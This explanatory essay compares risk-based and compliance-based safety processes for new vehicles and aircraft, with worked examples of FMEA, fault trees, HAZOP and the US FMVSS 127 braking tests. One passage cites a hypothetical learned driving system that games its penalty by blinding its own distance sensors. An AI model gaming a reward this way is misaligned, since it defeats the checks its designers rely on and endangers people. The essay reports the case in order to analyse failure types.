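# Risk-based and compliance-based safety processes, and how each finds hazards in new technology

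## Two ways to assure safety, and what makes a hazard novel

Before people use a new aircraft or car, its maker has to show that it is safe enough, and there are two main ways to do this. In a compliance-based process, which many writers call prescriptive, the maker follows a list set in advance of requirements for the product and its development, activities to carry out, and tests to pass. In a risk-based process, the maker identifies the hazards of the particular product, judges how severe and how likely the harm would be, and reduces the risk. The choice matters most for technology with no accident record, because there is little past experience to base rules on or to check risk estimates against.

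*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the contrast with a cliff. One regulator orders the owner to put a one-metre rail along the edge. Another sets only the goal that nobody shall fall off. Under the rail rule, the owner buys a rail and an inspector measures it, but nobody has to check whether the ground under the posts is crumbling or a small child can walk under the rail. Under the goal, the owner has to examine this particular cliff and work out how people might fall from it. The owner might then decide on a rail or a path further inland, but might also make a mistake, since the owner may know less about cliffs than whoever wrote the rule.

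Penny and colleagues describe prescriptive rules as a distillation of past experience. They mean this mostly as a criticism, because past experience may not fit an innovative industry. They were not neutral, since two of them worked for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, whose new goal-based rules for air traffic software the paper presents, and the other two worked for Adelard, which had helped to draft those rules. But past experience also makes a rule useful, because the owner who installs the rail benefits from the lessons of earlier falls without having to study them.

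### Hazard, failure mode, risk and safety case

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Hazard analysis is a structured procedure for deriving hazards and their causes from a description of the system. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one such method, gives the example of a nuclear power plant, where the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the location of the nearest town, which the plant's engineers don't control. The analysis focuses on the release because the engineers can control it.

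A failure mode is a way in which a component or function stops doing what it should. For instance, a sensor may stop sending data or stick at one reading. Failure modes can cause hazards, and people often confuse the two. Leveson and Thomas list calling "brake failure" a hazard among beginners' typical mistakes, because brake failure is a cause. The hazard would be a vehicle too close to an obstacle, which can happen even when the brakes work perfectly.

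Some standards define "hazard" more narrowly. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, ties the word to malfunctioning behaviour. Under that definition, a car that injures somebody while every part works as designed has no hazard. A companion standard, ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF), covers unsafe behaviour that occurs without a malfunction, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains. The broad definition is better for comparing the two processes because the narrow one would settle part of the comparison by definition.

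Risk has an older and more exact meaning. *Definitions and Terminology* traces it to a Royal Society paper of 1711 by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, and defines it as the expected value of the severity of harm. If hazard 1 leads to harm of severity s₁ with probability p₁, hazard 2 to harm of severity s₂ with probability p₂, and so on, then

risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

A one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills two people equals 0.0002 expected deaths a year. Engineers rarely have such precise numbers and often use coarse grades of likelihood and severity instead. Either way, they count only the hazards they have listed. A hazard that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the calculated risk, however large it is, so a low calculated risk is weak evidence that the list is complete.

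A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It consists of claims, evidence, and an argument connecting them. In the air traffic rules of Penny and colleagues, a developer might claim that a controller's display updates within a required number of seconds, offer test results as direct evidence, and add backing evidence that the tests are trustworthy. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, date the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and report that new British systems in defence, nuclear power and rail now need a safety case before approval. Two public inquiries, published in 1972 and 1990, did much to move British regulators towards setting goals. Habli and his colleagues also report that people disagree on what a safety case is, and that there is little empirical evidence that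 safety cases make anything safer. All three work at the University of York, where much of the founding research took place, so this admission goes against their own interest and deserves some weight.

### Three meanings of "risk-based"

"Risk-based" can describe a way of working, a style of regulation or a way of sorting products. These can occur together, but none implies the others.

The risk-based process is work that engineers do on one system. They can do it with no regulator in sight.

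Goal-based regulation is a way of writing requirements. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a study for the British government, uses the motorway as an example. A rule sets the limit at 70 miles an hour, while a goal requires drivers to go no faster than is prudent in the circumstances. A police officer enforcing the rule only has to check a driver's speed, not whether that speed was safe in fog. Under the goal, both the driver and the officer have to judge what is prudent. Goals therefore encourage a risk-based process, but they don't guarantee one. The owner of the cliff can respond to the goal "nobody shall fall off" by copying the neighbour's rail, without assessing the risks at their own cliff.

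"Risk-based" law sorts products or uses into tiers and puts heavier duties on the higher ones. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls the Act risk-based and, in the same passage, calls the European approach "more prescriptive". Both descriptions are right, because legislators weigh the risk of whole categories of use, and a company whose product falls into a high category must then meet set requirements and undergo a formal conformity assessment. Sorting a product into a tier determines how much scrutiny it gets but doesn't identify its particular hazards.

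### Why most regimes are mixtures

Regimes are rarely purely rule-based or goal-based. Most mix the two, in different ways, and Decker prefers to place them on a scale from more rule-like to more goal-like.

A rule may require firms to carry out a hazard analysis. Decker calls this management-based regulation. The law requires firms to plan, and the inspector checks whether a firm has an adequate plan and follows it, but does not measure the outcome. A firm can comply by doing risk-based work, but it may also comply by producing a document that merely resembles it, and an inspector may struggle to tell the difference.

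A hazard analysis may also determine which rules apply, as it does in ISO 26262. The developer first identifies hazards and rates each from A to D, with D the highest risk. The rating then determines which methods apply, according to fixed tables. Salay and colleagues reproduce the table for handling software errors, in which independent parallel redundancy (a second channel that does the same job separately) has no recommendation at levels A and B, is recommended at C and is strongly recommended at D. The first step is risk-based, and much of what follows is compliance-based. A hazard missed in the first step gets no rating, and therefore no methods from the tables.

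Compliance can also be part of a safety case. Penny and colleagues accept conformity with a standard as useful evidence for a claim, but they expect the developer to add evidence about how the product itself behaves. Guidance also tends to become more rigid over time. Decker cites commentators who found that enforcers turned broad goals into something close to rules, even when this reduced their own discretion.

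So labeling a mixed regime "risk-based" or "compliance-based" explains little about why it catches or misses a hazard. The explanation depends on which part of the regime was responsible.

### Degrees of novelty

A hazard is novel if it is absent from the rules, lists and accident records available when somebody assessed the system. Hazards can be more or less novel, and a hazard stops being novel once an investigator or researcher records it where the next assessor will look.

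The mildest kind of novel hazard is a known failure in a new product. Sensors have always broken, and new sensors in a new car will break too. The assessor only has to see that existing knowledge applies to the new product.

A new interaction between parts that each work is harder to foresee. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in coastal Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The region depends on car ferries. When the ferries sailed, the device disabled the rental cars on board because they were moving with their engines off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries both worked as intended, so testing each separately would not have revealed the hazard.

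The third degree is a new kind of failure, one missing from the usual lists of failures. Machine learning is the most commonly suggested source, but Salay and colleagues argue that a learned component has only one failure mode, a wrong output for some input, which conventional software has too. They give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that is trained by trial and error and penalised for driving too close to others. The car might learn to avoid the penalty by exploiting a weakness in its own sensors so that they no longer register close distances. They argue that such cases result from ordinary faults, here a badly designed penalty.

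That objection correctly describes how the failure looks from outside, but it is less convincing about the cause. A conventional program fails by departing from its specification, and Salay and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. Without one, a wrong output does not necessarily mean that something is broken. Engineers use the term "functional insufficiency" for a shortcoming of a function that causes harm although no component has failed. So some kinds of failure are new, though probably fewer than talk about machine learning suggests.

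### A braking system and its three hazards

A car's automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians can show all three degrees. Radar tracks objects ahead, and a computer estimates the time to collision, partly from the car's own speed, which wheel sensors measure. A camera image of the object goes to the pedestrian detector, a neural network, which is software that has learned from labelled pictures instead of following written rules for what a person looks like. If the time is short and the detector identifies a person, the car brakes hard. Otherwise, the driver controls the car.

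Three things that can go wrong serve as test hazards:

- (a) A wheel-speed sensor fails, the car misjudges its own speed, and it brakes too late or not at all.
- (b) The car brakes hard for an object that is not there, and the vehicle behind runs into it.
- (c) The detector misses people in an unfamiliar posture, and the car does not brake, although nothing has broken.

The broken sensor in (a) is a known failure in a new product. Strictly, it is a failure mode, and the late braking is the hazard. Hazard (c) is the functional insufficiency. Hazard (b) is harder to classify. The detector made an error of a kind its designers expect at some rate, the brakes obeyed a command, and the driver behind kept an ordinary distance. The collision comes from the combination of these, so (b) belongs mainly with the interactions.

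The system has a real counterpart in SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that uses a neural network. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it and published the whole safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its makers warn against ever putting it in a vehicle. Its operational design domain (the conditions in which it is supposed to work) is narrow and limited to rural roads.

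*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) provides measured evidence for (c). The study tested how often eight detectors missed people in different postures, using some 195,000 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. At one confidence setting, averaged over the detectors, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people in a walking stance, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than from behind. People seen from the side are often crossing the road. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors missed people with straight arms more often than people with bent arms, by 4.9 points, even though straight arms were three times as common in the images. However, the detectors had been trained on other image collections, where the proportions may differ. *Comparing Apples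 and Oranges* (2017) describes a collection of orchard images with more unusual postures, including people falling, people on ladders and a mannequin lying between the trees. Its makers added these because a person on the ground may be unable to get out of the way.

### What it takes to find a hazard

Finding a hazard means naming it, judging it serious, and acting on it before harm occurs. The SMIRK project did all three. Workshop participants named two hazards, "missed pedestrian" and "ghost braking". The team rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as possibly fatal and hardly controllable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. Borg and colleagues then wrote requirements, for example that the detector miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and that a separate mechanism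 reject images unlike anything in the training data.

Each part can go wrong while the others go well. Whether a hazard has been named depends on how specific the name is. "Missed pedestrian" covers hazard (c) in a general way, but a tester wouldn't know from it to put somebody on the ground in front of the car. "Ghost braking" covers (b), although the paper never mentions the vehicle behind. Anyone counting the hazards that rival methods "found" therefore has to decide first how broadly to read such phrases, because the count can depend on it.

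Judgements about risk can be wrong without anyone noticing. The rating for missed pedestrians assumes that the driver is watching the road. Salay and colleagues warn that drivers grow complacent when they think the assistance is smarter than it is, and that their skill declines as automation takes over. If they are right, a missed pedestrian is less controllable than the SMIRK team supposed, and becomes even less so the better the system works on ordinary days.

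The Mars Polar Lander is an example of a failure to act. Leveson and Thomas recount that the sensors on its landing legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected but was left out of the software requirements, so the software took the signals for a touchdown and shut the engines off 40 metres above the surface.

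## How a compliance-based process finds hazards and admits new technology

In a compliance-based process, regulators and standards committees do most of the hazard-finding before the developer starts. They study earlier products and accidents and turn what they learn into requirements. Most such processes also include a hazard analysis of the new product, but mainly to decide how strict the requirements should be.

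### From the applicable rules to the audit

The developer first agrees with the authority on which rules apply. For aircraft software, the central document is DO-178C, a standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts. The FAA's *AC 20-115D*, a circular on its use, divides the guidance into objectives for the software's development, activities that meet those objectives, and descriptions of the evidence. An earlier circular, the FAA's *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013), described DO-178C as one acceptable way to show compliance but not the only one. A company may propose another method, but it must persuade the authority that the method is good enough.

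The software then gets a level from A to E, which determines how much work it needs. The level depends on how severe the effect of a failure would be, according to *What Is DO-178C?*, a guide by the software vendor Jama Software. Software whose failure could be catastrophic gets the most stringent level, and software with no effect on safety has no objectives to meet.

The developers then carry out the activities for that level. The International Federation of Airworthiness lists reviews, analysis of the code without running it, and tests of single units, of units working together and of the whole system. Programmers also have to trace each detailed requirement to the code that implements it. Wind River's *What Is DO-178C?* explains that, for some objectives, someone who didn't write the code must check it.

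The most demanding activity is a test criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose the braking computer contains the instruction "brake if the time to collision is short and the object is a person". The tester has to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough:

- The time is short and the object is a person, so the car brakes.
- The time is long and the object is a person, so it doesn't.
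- The time is short and the object is not a person, so it doesn't.

A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. Ten conditions therefore need at least 11 tests instead of 1,024. The method is good at finding code that fails to use a required condition, but it can't find a condition that nobody wrote down. If no requirement mentions the vehicle behind, the code contains nothing about that vehicle, and the tester can reach full coverage without considering it.

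Finally, the developer collects the evidence for each objective, and auditors review it at set stages. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* lists verification as the third of these stages and certification as the fourth.

### Where the hazard analysis sits

The National Academies list eight steps in developing a typical safety-critical system, with hazard analysis first and certification last. Standards differ in how many of these steps they cover.

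Hazard analysis takes place outside DO-178C. As Jama Software points out, the software level comes from a separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft system, which follows its own guidelines. If the assessors overlook a way the software could endanger the aircraft, the software team may be given too low a level and still meet every objective for that level.

ISO 26262, the car standard, includes the hazard analysis. The developer grades each hazard from A to D by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the driver could control it. There is no official conversion between these grades and the aviation levels, so a component approved for aircraft needs new evidence before it can go into a car.

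In the functional hazard analysis of the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, engineers go through the system's functions and ask what would happen if each went wrong. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) describes how they then combine each hazard's severity with the software's control category, which is 1 for autonomous software and higher for software with less authority. This gives a criticality index, which sets the "level of rigour", a list of tasks to complete. For a catastrophic hazard, software in control category 1 or 2 gets index 1, the most demanding. Software in category 3, where something else can catch its errors, gets index 2 and doesn't need code-level analysis such as MC/DC.

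In the braking system, a computer that brakes hard before the driver can intervene would probably get index 1, because ghost braking can kill. If a second, independent system had to confirm each braking command, the index might be 2 instead. Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend reducing the authority of machine-learning software in this way, since a neural network probably can't pass the code-level analysis. The table therefore gives developers a reason to choose a safer design, but also a reason to describe their software as less autonomous than it is.

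None of these standards requires the developer to estimate how likely the software is to fail. Careful development takes the place of that estimate. This is reasonable because software faults come from design mistakes rather than wear, but completing the tasks doesn't produce a probability of failure.

### How a hazard gets onto the list

Regulators usually add a hazard to the list after it has hurt somebody. Investigators establish the cause, a regulator proposes a rule, companies and members of the public comment on it, and the final rule includes a test. The process can stall at any step.

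The compliance-based process is still at an early stage with ghost braking in trucks. In May 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks that braked with nothing in front of them. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, reports 18 complaints, some about trucks that came to a complete stop in their lane. The investigation was still open more than three years later.

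Automatic emergency braking for cars has got further, and its dates allow a rough estimate of the delay. Congress ordered a rule in November 2021. NHTSA proposed it in June 2023 and issued the final version, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), in May 2024. Most carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The final rule therefore came two and a half years after Congress ordered it, and most carmakers won't have to comply until almost eight years after the order.

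It may take almost ten years, because on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Despite that title, the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule. Carmakers are also challenging FMVSS 127 in court, but the case has been on hold since February 2025.

One case can't establish a typical delay, and this one has no clear starting point, because drivers were hitting pedestrians long before automatic braking was possible. But other rules have taken longer than two and a half years. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* cites a Congressional Research Service report, which found that by 2022 NHTSA had issued six of the 22 rules Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015, all six of them late.

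The same article argues that delay can be useful. Congress also ordered automatic braking for heavy trucks in 2021, and regulators received truckers' reports of false braking before any mandate took effect. The magazine represents truckers who oppose the mandate, but the argument is sound to the extent that a rule adopted before anyone understands the technology can force a new hazard onto every vehicle.

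Correcting an item on the list can be much faster than adding one. FMVSS 127 originally had an error in the test where a pedestrian steps out from behind parked cars. NHTSA fixed it in November 2024, about six months after issuing the rule (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

### What the US braking tests would expose

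The rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), sets out six situations with a pedestrian mannequin. The car has to warn the driver and then stop or slow by itself, without touching the mannequin.

| Situation | Mannequin | Car's speed (km/h) | Mannequin's speed (km/h) | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
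| Crosses from the right, in line with the right quarter of the car | Adult | 10–60 | 5 | Daylight |
| Crosses from the right, in line with the middle of the car | Adult | 10–60 | 5 | Daylight and dark |
| Crosses from the left, in line with the middle of the car | Adult | 10–60 | 8 | Daylight |
| Crosses from behind two parked cars on the right | Child | 10–50 | 5 | Daylight |
| Stands in the road, facing away from the car | Adult | 10–55 | 0 | Daylight and dark |
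| Walks ahead in the car's direction | Adult | 10–65 | 5 | Daylight and dark |

Testers run the dark tests with low beams and again with high beams. Each approach starts four seconds before the collision would happen, so the starting distance is

distance = 4.0 s × (car's speed − mannequin's speed in the same direction).

For a car at 60 km/h and a pedestrian crossing at a right angle, this is about 67 metres.

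The rule sets equally exact conditions for the surroundings. The road must be dry, there must be no rain or fog, the sensors must be clean, and the sun must not be low in front of the car. Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux and darkness tests at most 0.2 lux, so the car is not tested at the light levels of dusk or most lamplit streets. Every mannequin is upright, so a car that fails to recognise a person lying in the road could still pass.

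The tests in force would not expose hazard (a), the broken wheel-speed sensor. Testers use a car in working order and don't test while its malfunction light is on. The rule requires the system to check continuously for malfunctions and warn the driver when it detects one, but no test procedure has a tester disconnect a sensor and watch for the light. NHTSA's 2026 proposal would add procedures to test this requirement. For now, finding (a) depends on the carmaker's own analysis of component failures.

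Two tests check for hazard (b), ghost braking, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked dummy cars 4.5 metres apart. The car fails if it adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) or more to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. A car that mistakes the plate for an obstacle would therefore fail, and the carmaker would discover the problem before selling the car.

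But the same car might brake for something else. Truckers told regulators that the shadow of an overpass, or a guardrail on a bend, had set off their brakes. The tests for cars take place on a straight path, with no bridges or signs overhead and no stray objects within 7.4 metres on either side. No vehicle follows the test car, so testers measure the unwanted braking but not the risk of a collision that makes it dangerous. The tests cover (b) for the two triggers in the rule, but badly for any others.

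Tests like these do find weaknesses under the conditions they cover. In preliminary results from NHTSA's car-rating programme, model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Almost all new cars had automatic braking by then, so having the equipment did not guarantee that it worked well at night.

### Formal routes for new technology

Aviation authorities have several ways to deal with a design that doesn't fit the rules. When existing standards don't adequately cover a novel or unusual feature, the FAA can write a special condition, an extra requirement meant to provide the same level of safety as those standards. It did this for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. Before writing a special condition, the FAA and the manufacturer often work through an issue paper, which records an open certification question, each side's position and the eventual answer.

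An equivalent-safety finding is for a design that doesn't meet the letter of a requirement but provides the same level of safety in another way. The cliff owner might ask for one after planting a dense hedge instead of installing the one-metre rail. An exemption goes further and releases the applicant from a requirement. The applicant has to argue that the exemption is in the public interest and won't harm safety.

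A regulator can also change the rule. In 2026 the US Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports. Regulators wrote such rules for cars with human drivers, so a driverless car can break them without being less safe.

Prescribed techniques can cause similar trouble. Becht (2010), in *Moving Towards Goal-based Safety Management*, complains that many standards demand specific methods instead of letting developers choose methods that suit their system. He accepts that this works well for some systems but says it hinders others.

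All of these routes depend on somebody recognising that a feature is new. This is easy when the feature breaks a rule, as a missing brake pedal does, but much harder when the product meets every rule and creates a hazard that none of them mentions. The anti-theft device in the rental cars that shut down on the ferries worked as such a device should, so an official checking it against the relevant requirements would have had no reason to ask for a special condition.

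FMVSS 127 tests whether the car stops and doesn't prescribe how it recognises a pedestrian. A carmaker can replace hand-written image processing with a neural network and run the same tests, with no exemption or special approval. This makes the rule very open to new technology, but the change triggers no extra examination. Manufacturers also have little reason to ask for one, because they lose time when a feature counts as new.

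### What lists do well

A list of required tests can cover a hazard that a project's engineers don't know about, whereas a hazard analysis depends on what the team knows. For example, an engineer who has worked only with cameras might not expect radar to mistake a flat steel plate for an obstacle. Under FMVSS 127, the engineer doesn't have to think of this, because the required tests include driving over such a plate.

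Checking a list is also fairly easy. The braking tests need a track, some mannequins and dummy cars, and the pedestrian tests have a clear result because any contact is a failure. By contrast, an inspector who reviews a hazard analysis has to understand the system almost as well as its designers do, and a second inspector may still reach a different verdict.

Fixed tests also make products comparable. In 2015, NHTSA added automatic braking to its car-rating programme for model year 2018 cars (NHTSA, 2025). When every car goes through the same test, buyers can see which ones pass. Buyers can't compare two companies' hazard analyses this way, because each team chose its own hazards and judged their severity itself.

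A regulator can enforce a list against a company that doesn't want to comply, and this is the hardest advantage to replace. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit automatic braking to nearly all their US vehicles by 2022, and by the end of 2023 each had fitted it to at least 95 per cent, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. They largely kept their promise without a rule, though a little late. But critics said only a government rule could guarantee that the systems worked, and the later trouble with low light supports their view. Under FMVSS 127, a carmaker that can't certify a model as compliant is not allowed to sell it.

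That power also helps explain why rules take so long. A sales ban is expensive, so the carmakers' association went to court, calling the requirements practically impossible to meet with available technology. Land Line reports that NHTSA cited the risk of such bans as a reason for proposing the later deadline. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and a danger to everyone on the road. NHTSA had earlier estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year once in effect.

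## How hazard analysis derives hazards from a design

Carmakers rely on hazard analysis to find dangers that the required tests don't cover, such as a broken wheel-speed sensor. Three of the main methods are failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis, and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). All three are decades old and standard practice in many industries, according to Teikari's *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (2014). Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is newer.

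*Safety*, a textbook chapter on products that use machine learning, describes two directions for hazard analysis. In a forward analysis, engineers start with something that might go wrong and ask whether it could lead to a hazard, so they need to know how things go wrong. In a backward analysis, they start with the hazard and look for its causes, so they need to know which hazard to start from.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

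In FMEA, engineers start with a list of the system's components and ask how each one could fail and what would happen next. They record the failure mode, its cause and its effect on the whole system in a worksheet, and then decide what to change. According to Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, the method goes back to a 1949 procedure for weapons systems, and NASA used it on the Apollo programme. Thomas wrote that report to promote STPA, a competing method, and later wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, so he is not a neutral critic of the older methods.

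Many teams also give each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the cause arises. Detection is how likely the existing checks are to miss the problem, so a high score is bad. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number. Here are two rows for the braking system, with invented scores:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
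|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel-speed sensor | Sticks at a low reading | The car brakes too late | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Warning buzzer | Sounds for no reason | The noise annoys the driver | 3 | 7 | 6 | 126 |

On these scores, the team would deal with the buzzer before the sensor, although only the sensor is likely to get somebody killed.

Multiplying the scores is open to dispute because they are ordinal. A higher number means a worse grade, but the gaps between grades have no fixed size, so a severity of 9 is not necessarily three times as bad as a severity of 3. If the top two grades were numbered 12 and 15 instead of 9 and 10, the grades would stay in the same order, but the sensor would score 144 and overtake the buzzer. The ranking therefore depends partly on arbitrary labels. De Moivre's formula for risk also multiplies, but it multiplies a probability by an amount of harm, so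 doubling either one doubles the expected harm. The risk priority number can still help a team decide what to discuss first, provided that the team looks at every severe failure, however low its risk priority number.

FMEA finds hazard (a), the broken wheel-speed sensor, almost automatically, because the sensor is on the parts list and engineers know from experience how such sensors fail. Software is harder to analyse. Teikari points out that its failure modes are generally unknown, so the team has to rely on the judgement of software experts.

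Hazard (b), hard braking for an object that is not there, is also harder to find this way. The radar may be working correctly, because a steel plate does reflect its signal. An engineer who asks only how the radar can break may never think of the plate. The team is more likely to find the hazard if it lists functions instead of components and asks how "brake for pedestrians" could go wrong, since braking without a pedestrian is an obvious answer. But the engineers still have to trace the effect beyond their own car to the vehicle behind.

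In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) carried out a functional FMEA of this kind for NHTSA on brakes with antilock, traction and stability control. One part of their worksheet covers unintended vehicle deceleration. However, they had already listed the vehicle-level hazards using HAZOP and the first part of STPA, and they used FMEA to look for causes.

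FMEA also deals with one failure at a time. If the car has two wheel-speed sensors and needs only one, the row for each sensor lists the other as the backup, and no row covers the failure of both.

### Fault tree analysis

Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1961 to find combinations of failures that could launch a Minuteman missile by accident. The analyst begins with an unwanted event, called the top event, and asks what could cause it. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. The analyst repeats the question for each cause until reaching basic events, such as the failure of a single part.

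An early fault tree from Bell Laboratories, which Thomas reproduces, shows how a hot water tank can burst. The tank bursts only if the relief valve fails to open and the heating also fails to shut off, because of a fault in the temperature device, the controller or the gas valve. The tree therefore has three minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures that cause the top event (here, the burst), with no unnecessary failures included. The relief valve is in all three, so it deserves the most attention.

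For the braking system, a small tree might look like this:

- Top event: the car brakes too late or not at all for a pedestrian. Any one of these is enough:
  - The computer misjudges the car's own speed. This takes both of the following:
    - Wheel-speed sensor 1 fails.
    - Wheel-speed sensor 2 fails.
  - The radar does not track the pedestrian.
  - The detector does not recognise the pedestrian.
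  - The brakes do not respond to the command.

If the analyst knows how likely each basic event is, the tree also gives a probability for the top event. Take some invented numbers for the two sensors, and suppose that each fails on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same trip is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000.

Now suppose that both cables run through the same connector, and that water gets into it on one trip in a million and disables both sensors. The analyst should have added this as another branch. The chance of losing both sensors is then

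1/100,000,000 + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/990,000,

which is about a hundred times worse. For the original tree to be that far out because of wrong numbers alone, each sensor would have to fail ten times as often as the analyst assumed. Someone might discover such an error from repair records. An omitted branch is harder to discover because nobody is collecting data on it, so it usually matters more than a wrong number.

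Teikari's worked example contains a wrong number. Two pumps supply a tank, either of which is enough, and each can fail in four ways, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 minimal cut sets. If every fault has a probability of 1 in 100, as Teikari states, the tank loses its supply with a probability of about 16 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0016. The printed answer is 0.148, which fits faults with a probability of 1 in 10. A reader can catch this error by hand because the tree shows what belongs in the sum, but can't tell from the tree whether the pumps share a power cable.

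Engineers have wrongly assumed that failures were independent in real systems. The Challenger space shuttle had two supposedly redundant O-rings, a primary and a backup, to seal each joint of its booster rockets. Thomas explains that low temperature and mechanical pressure affected both rings, which contributed to their simultaneous failure in 1986.

Fault trees also often omit branches. Thomas shows part of a fault tree for a real aircraft collision avoidance system. That part includes an alert that never appears and a controller who mistakes the alert for a false alarm, but not a controller who doesn't notice it. Thomas argues that fault tree analysis has rules for combining causes but gives little guidance on how to find them or when to stop. Analysts often leave software as a single box with nothing underneath. The pedestrian detector in the tree above is such a box, and hazard (c), the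 missed person in an unfamiliar posture, would be inside it.

The tree reaches hazard (a) easily, and it handles the second sensor better than FMEA does. It can't reach (b) from the top event of late braking, because that tree has no place for unnecessary braking, however carefully the analyst extends it. Somebody has to start a second tree with the top event "the vehicle behind runs into the car after it brakes for nothing". That tree can represent (b) quite well. An AND gate would join the false braking command to a vehicle close behind, and the usual symbols include one for an external event that isn't a failure. But somebody has to find the hazard before choosing that top event, so the tree only helps to explain it.

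### HAZOP

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. The team first defines what the system should do and where its boundary lies, then divides it into sections. It combines standard guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than" with properties of each section. For instance, "more" and "flow" give the deviation "increased flow". Specialists from different fields discuss the consequences of each deviation in a series of meetings. If a deviation could cause an accident, they look for its causes and decide whether the existing safeguards are adequate. Teikari expects the study to take several weeks.

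Applied to the function "brake for a pedestrian", four guide words might produce these entries:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The car does not brake | The brakes lose hydraulic pressure | The car hits the pedestrian at full speed |
| Late | The car brakes too late | A wheel-speed sensor sticks at a low reading | The car hits the pedestrian at reduced speed |
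| More | The car brakes harder than it needs to | The computer underestimates the distance | The car jolts its occupants, and the vehicle behind may hit it |
| Other than | The car brakes for something other than a pedestrian | The radar picks up a steel plate and the detector takes a shadow on it for a person | The vehicle behind runs into the car |

Hazard (a) appears as a cause in the row for "late". HAZOP finds it less directly than FMEA does, because someone in the meeting has to think of the sensor. Hazard (b) appears in the last row, where HAZOP has an advantage because the team starts from a deviation and doesn't need a broken part. The words "other than" lead the team to ask what else the car might brake for, and the last column leads them to ask who would get hurt. A team that thinks only about its own car could still write only "discomfort for the occupants".

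A deviation is a departure from what somebody intended, so the deviations a team can find depend on how it states the intention. The anti-theft device that disabled rental cars on the ferries did not deviate at all if its intention was "disable the car when it moves with the engine off". If the team had instead written "disable the car when a thief moves it", the words "other than" could have led them to ask who else moves a parked car. Somebody might then have mentioned tow trucks, and perhaps ferries.

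Engineers have adapted the guide words to software by turning them into phrases such as "function executes when trigger conditions are not satisfied". Teikari describes a Korean project that applied these phrases to the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The worst hazard was that the system wouldn't shut the reactor down when it should, and the second worst was that it would shut it down without reason. The braking system can fail in the same two ways, by not braking for a pedestrian or by braking without reason (ghost braking).

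The Korean team asked, among other things, what would happen if a sensor reading fell below its possible range. They found that the software handled this correctly, but only after finishing all its other calculations. They judged the delay harmless but clumsy, and recommended that the software react sooner.

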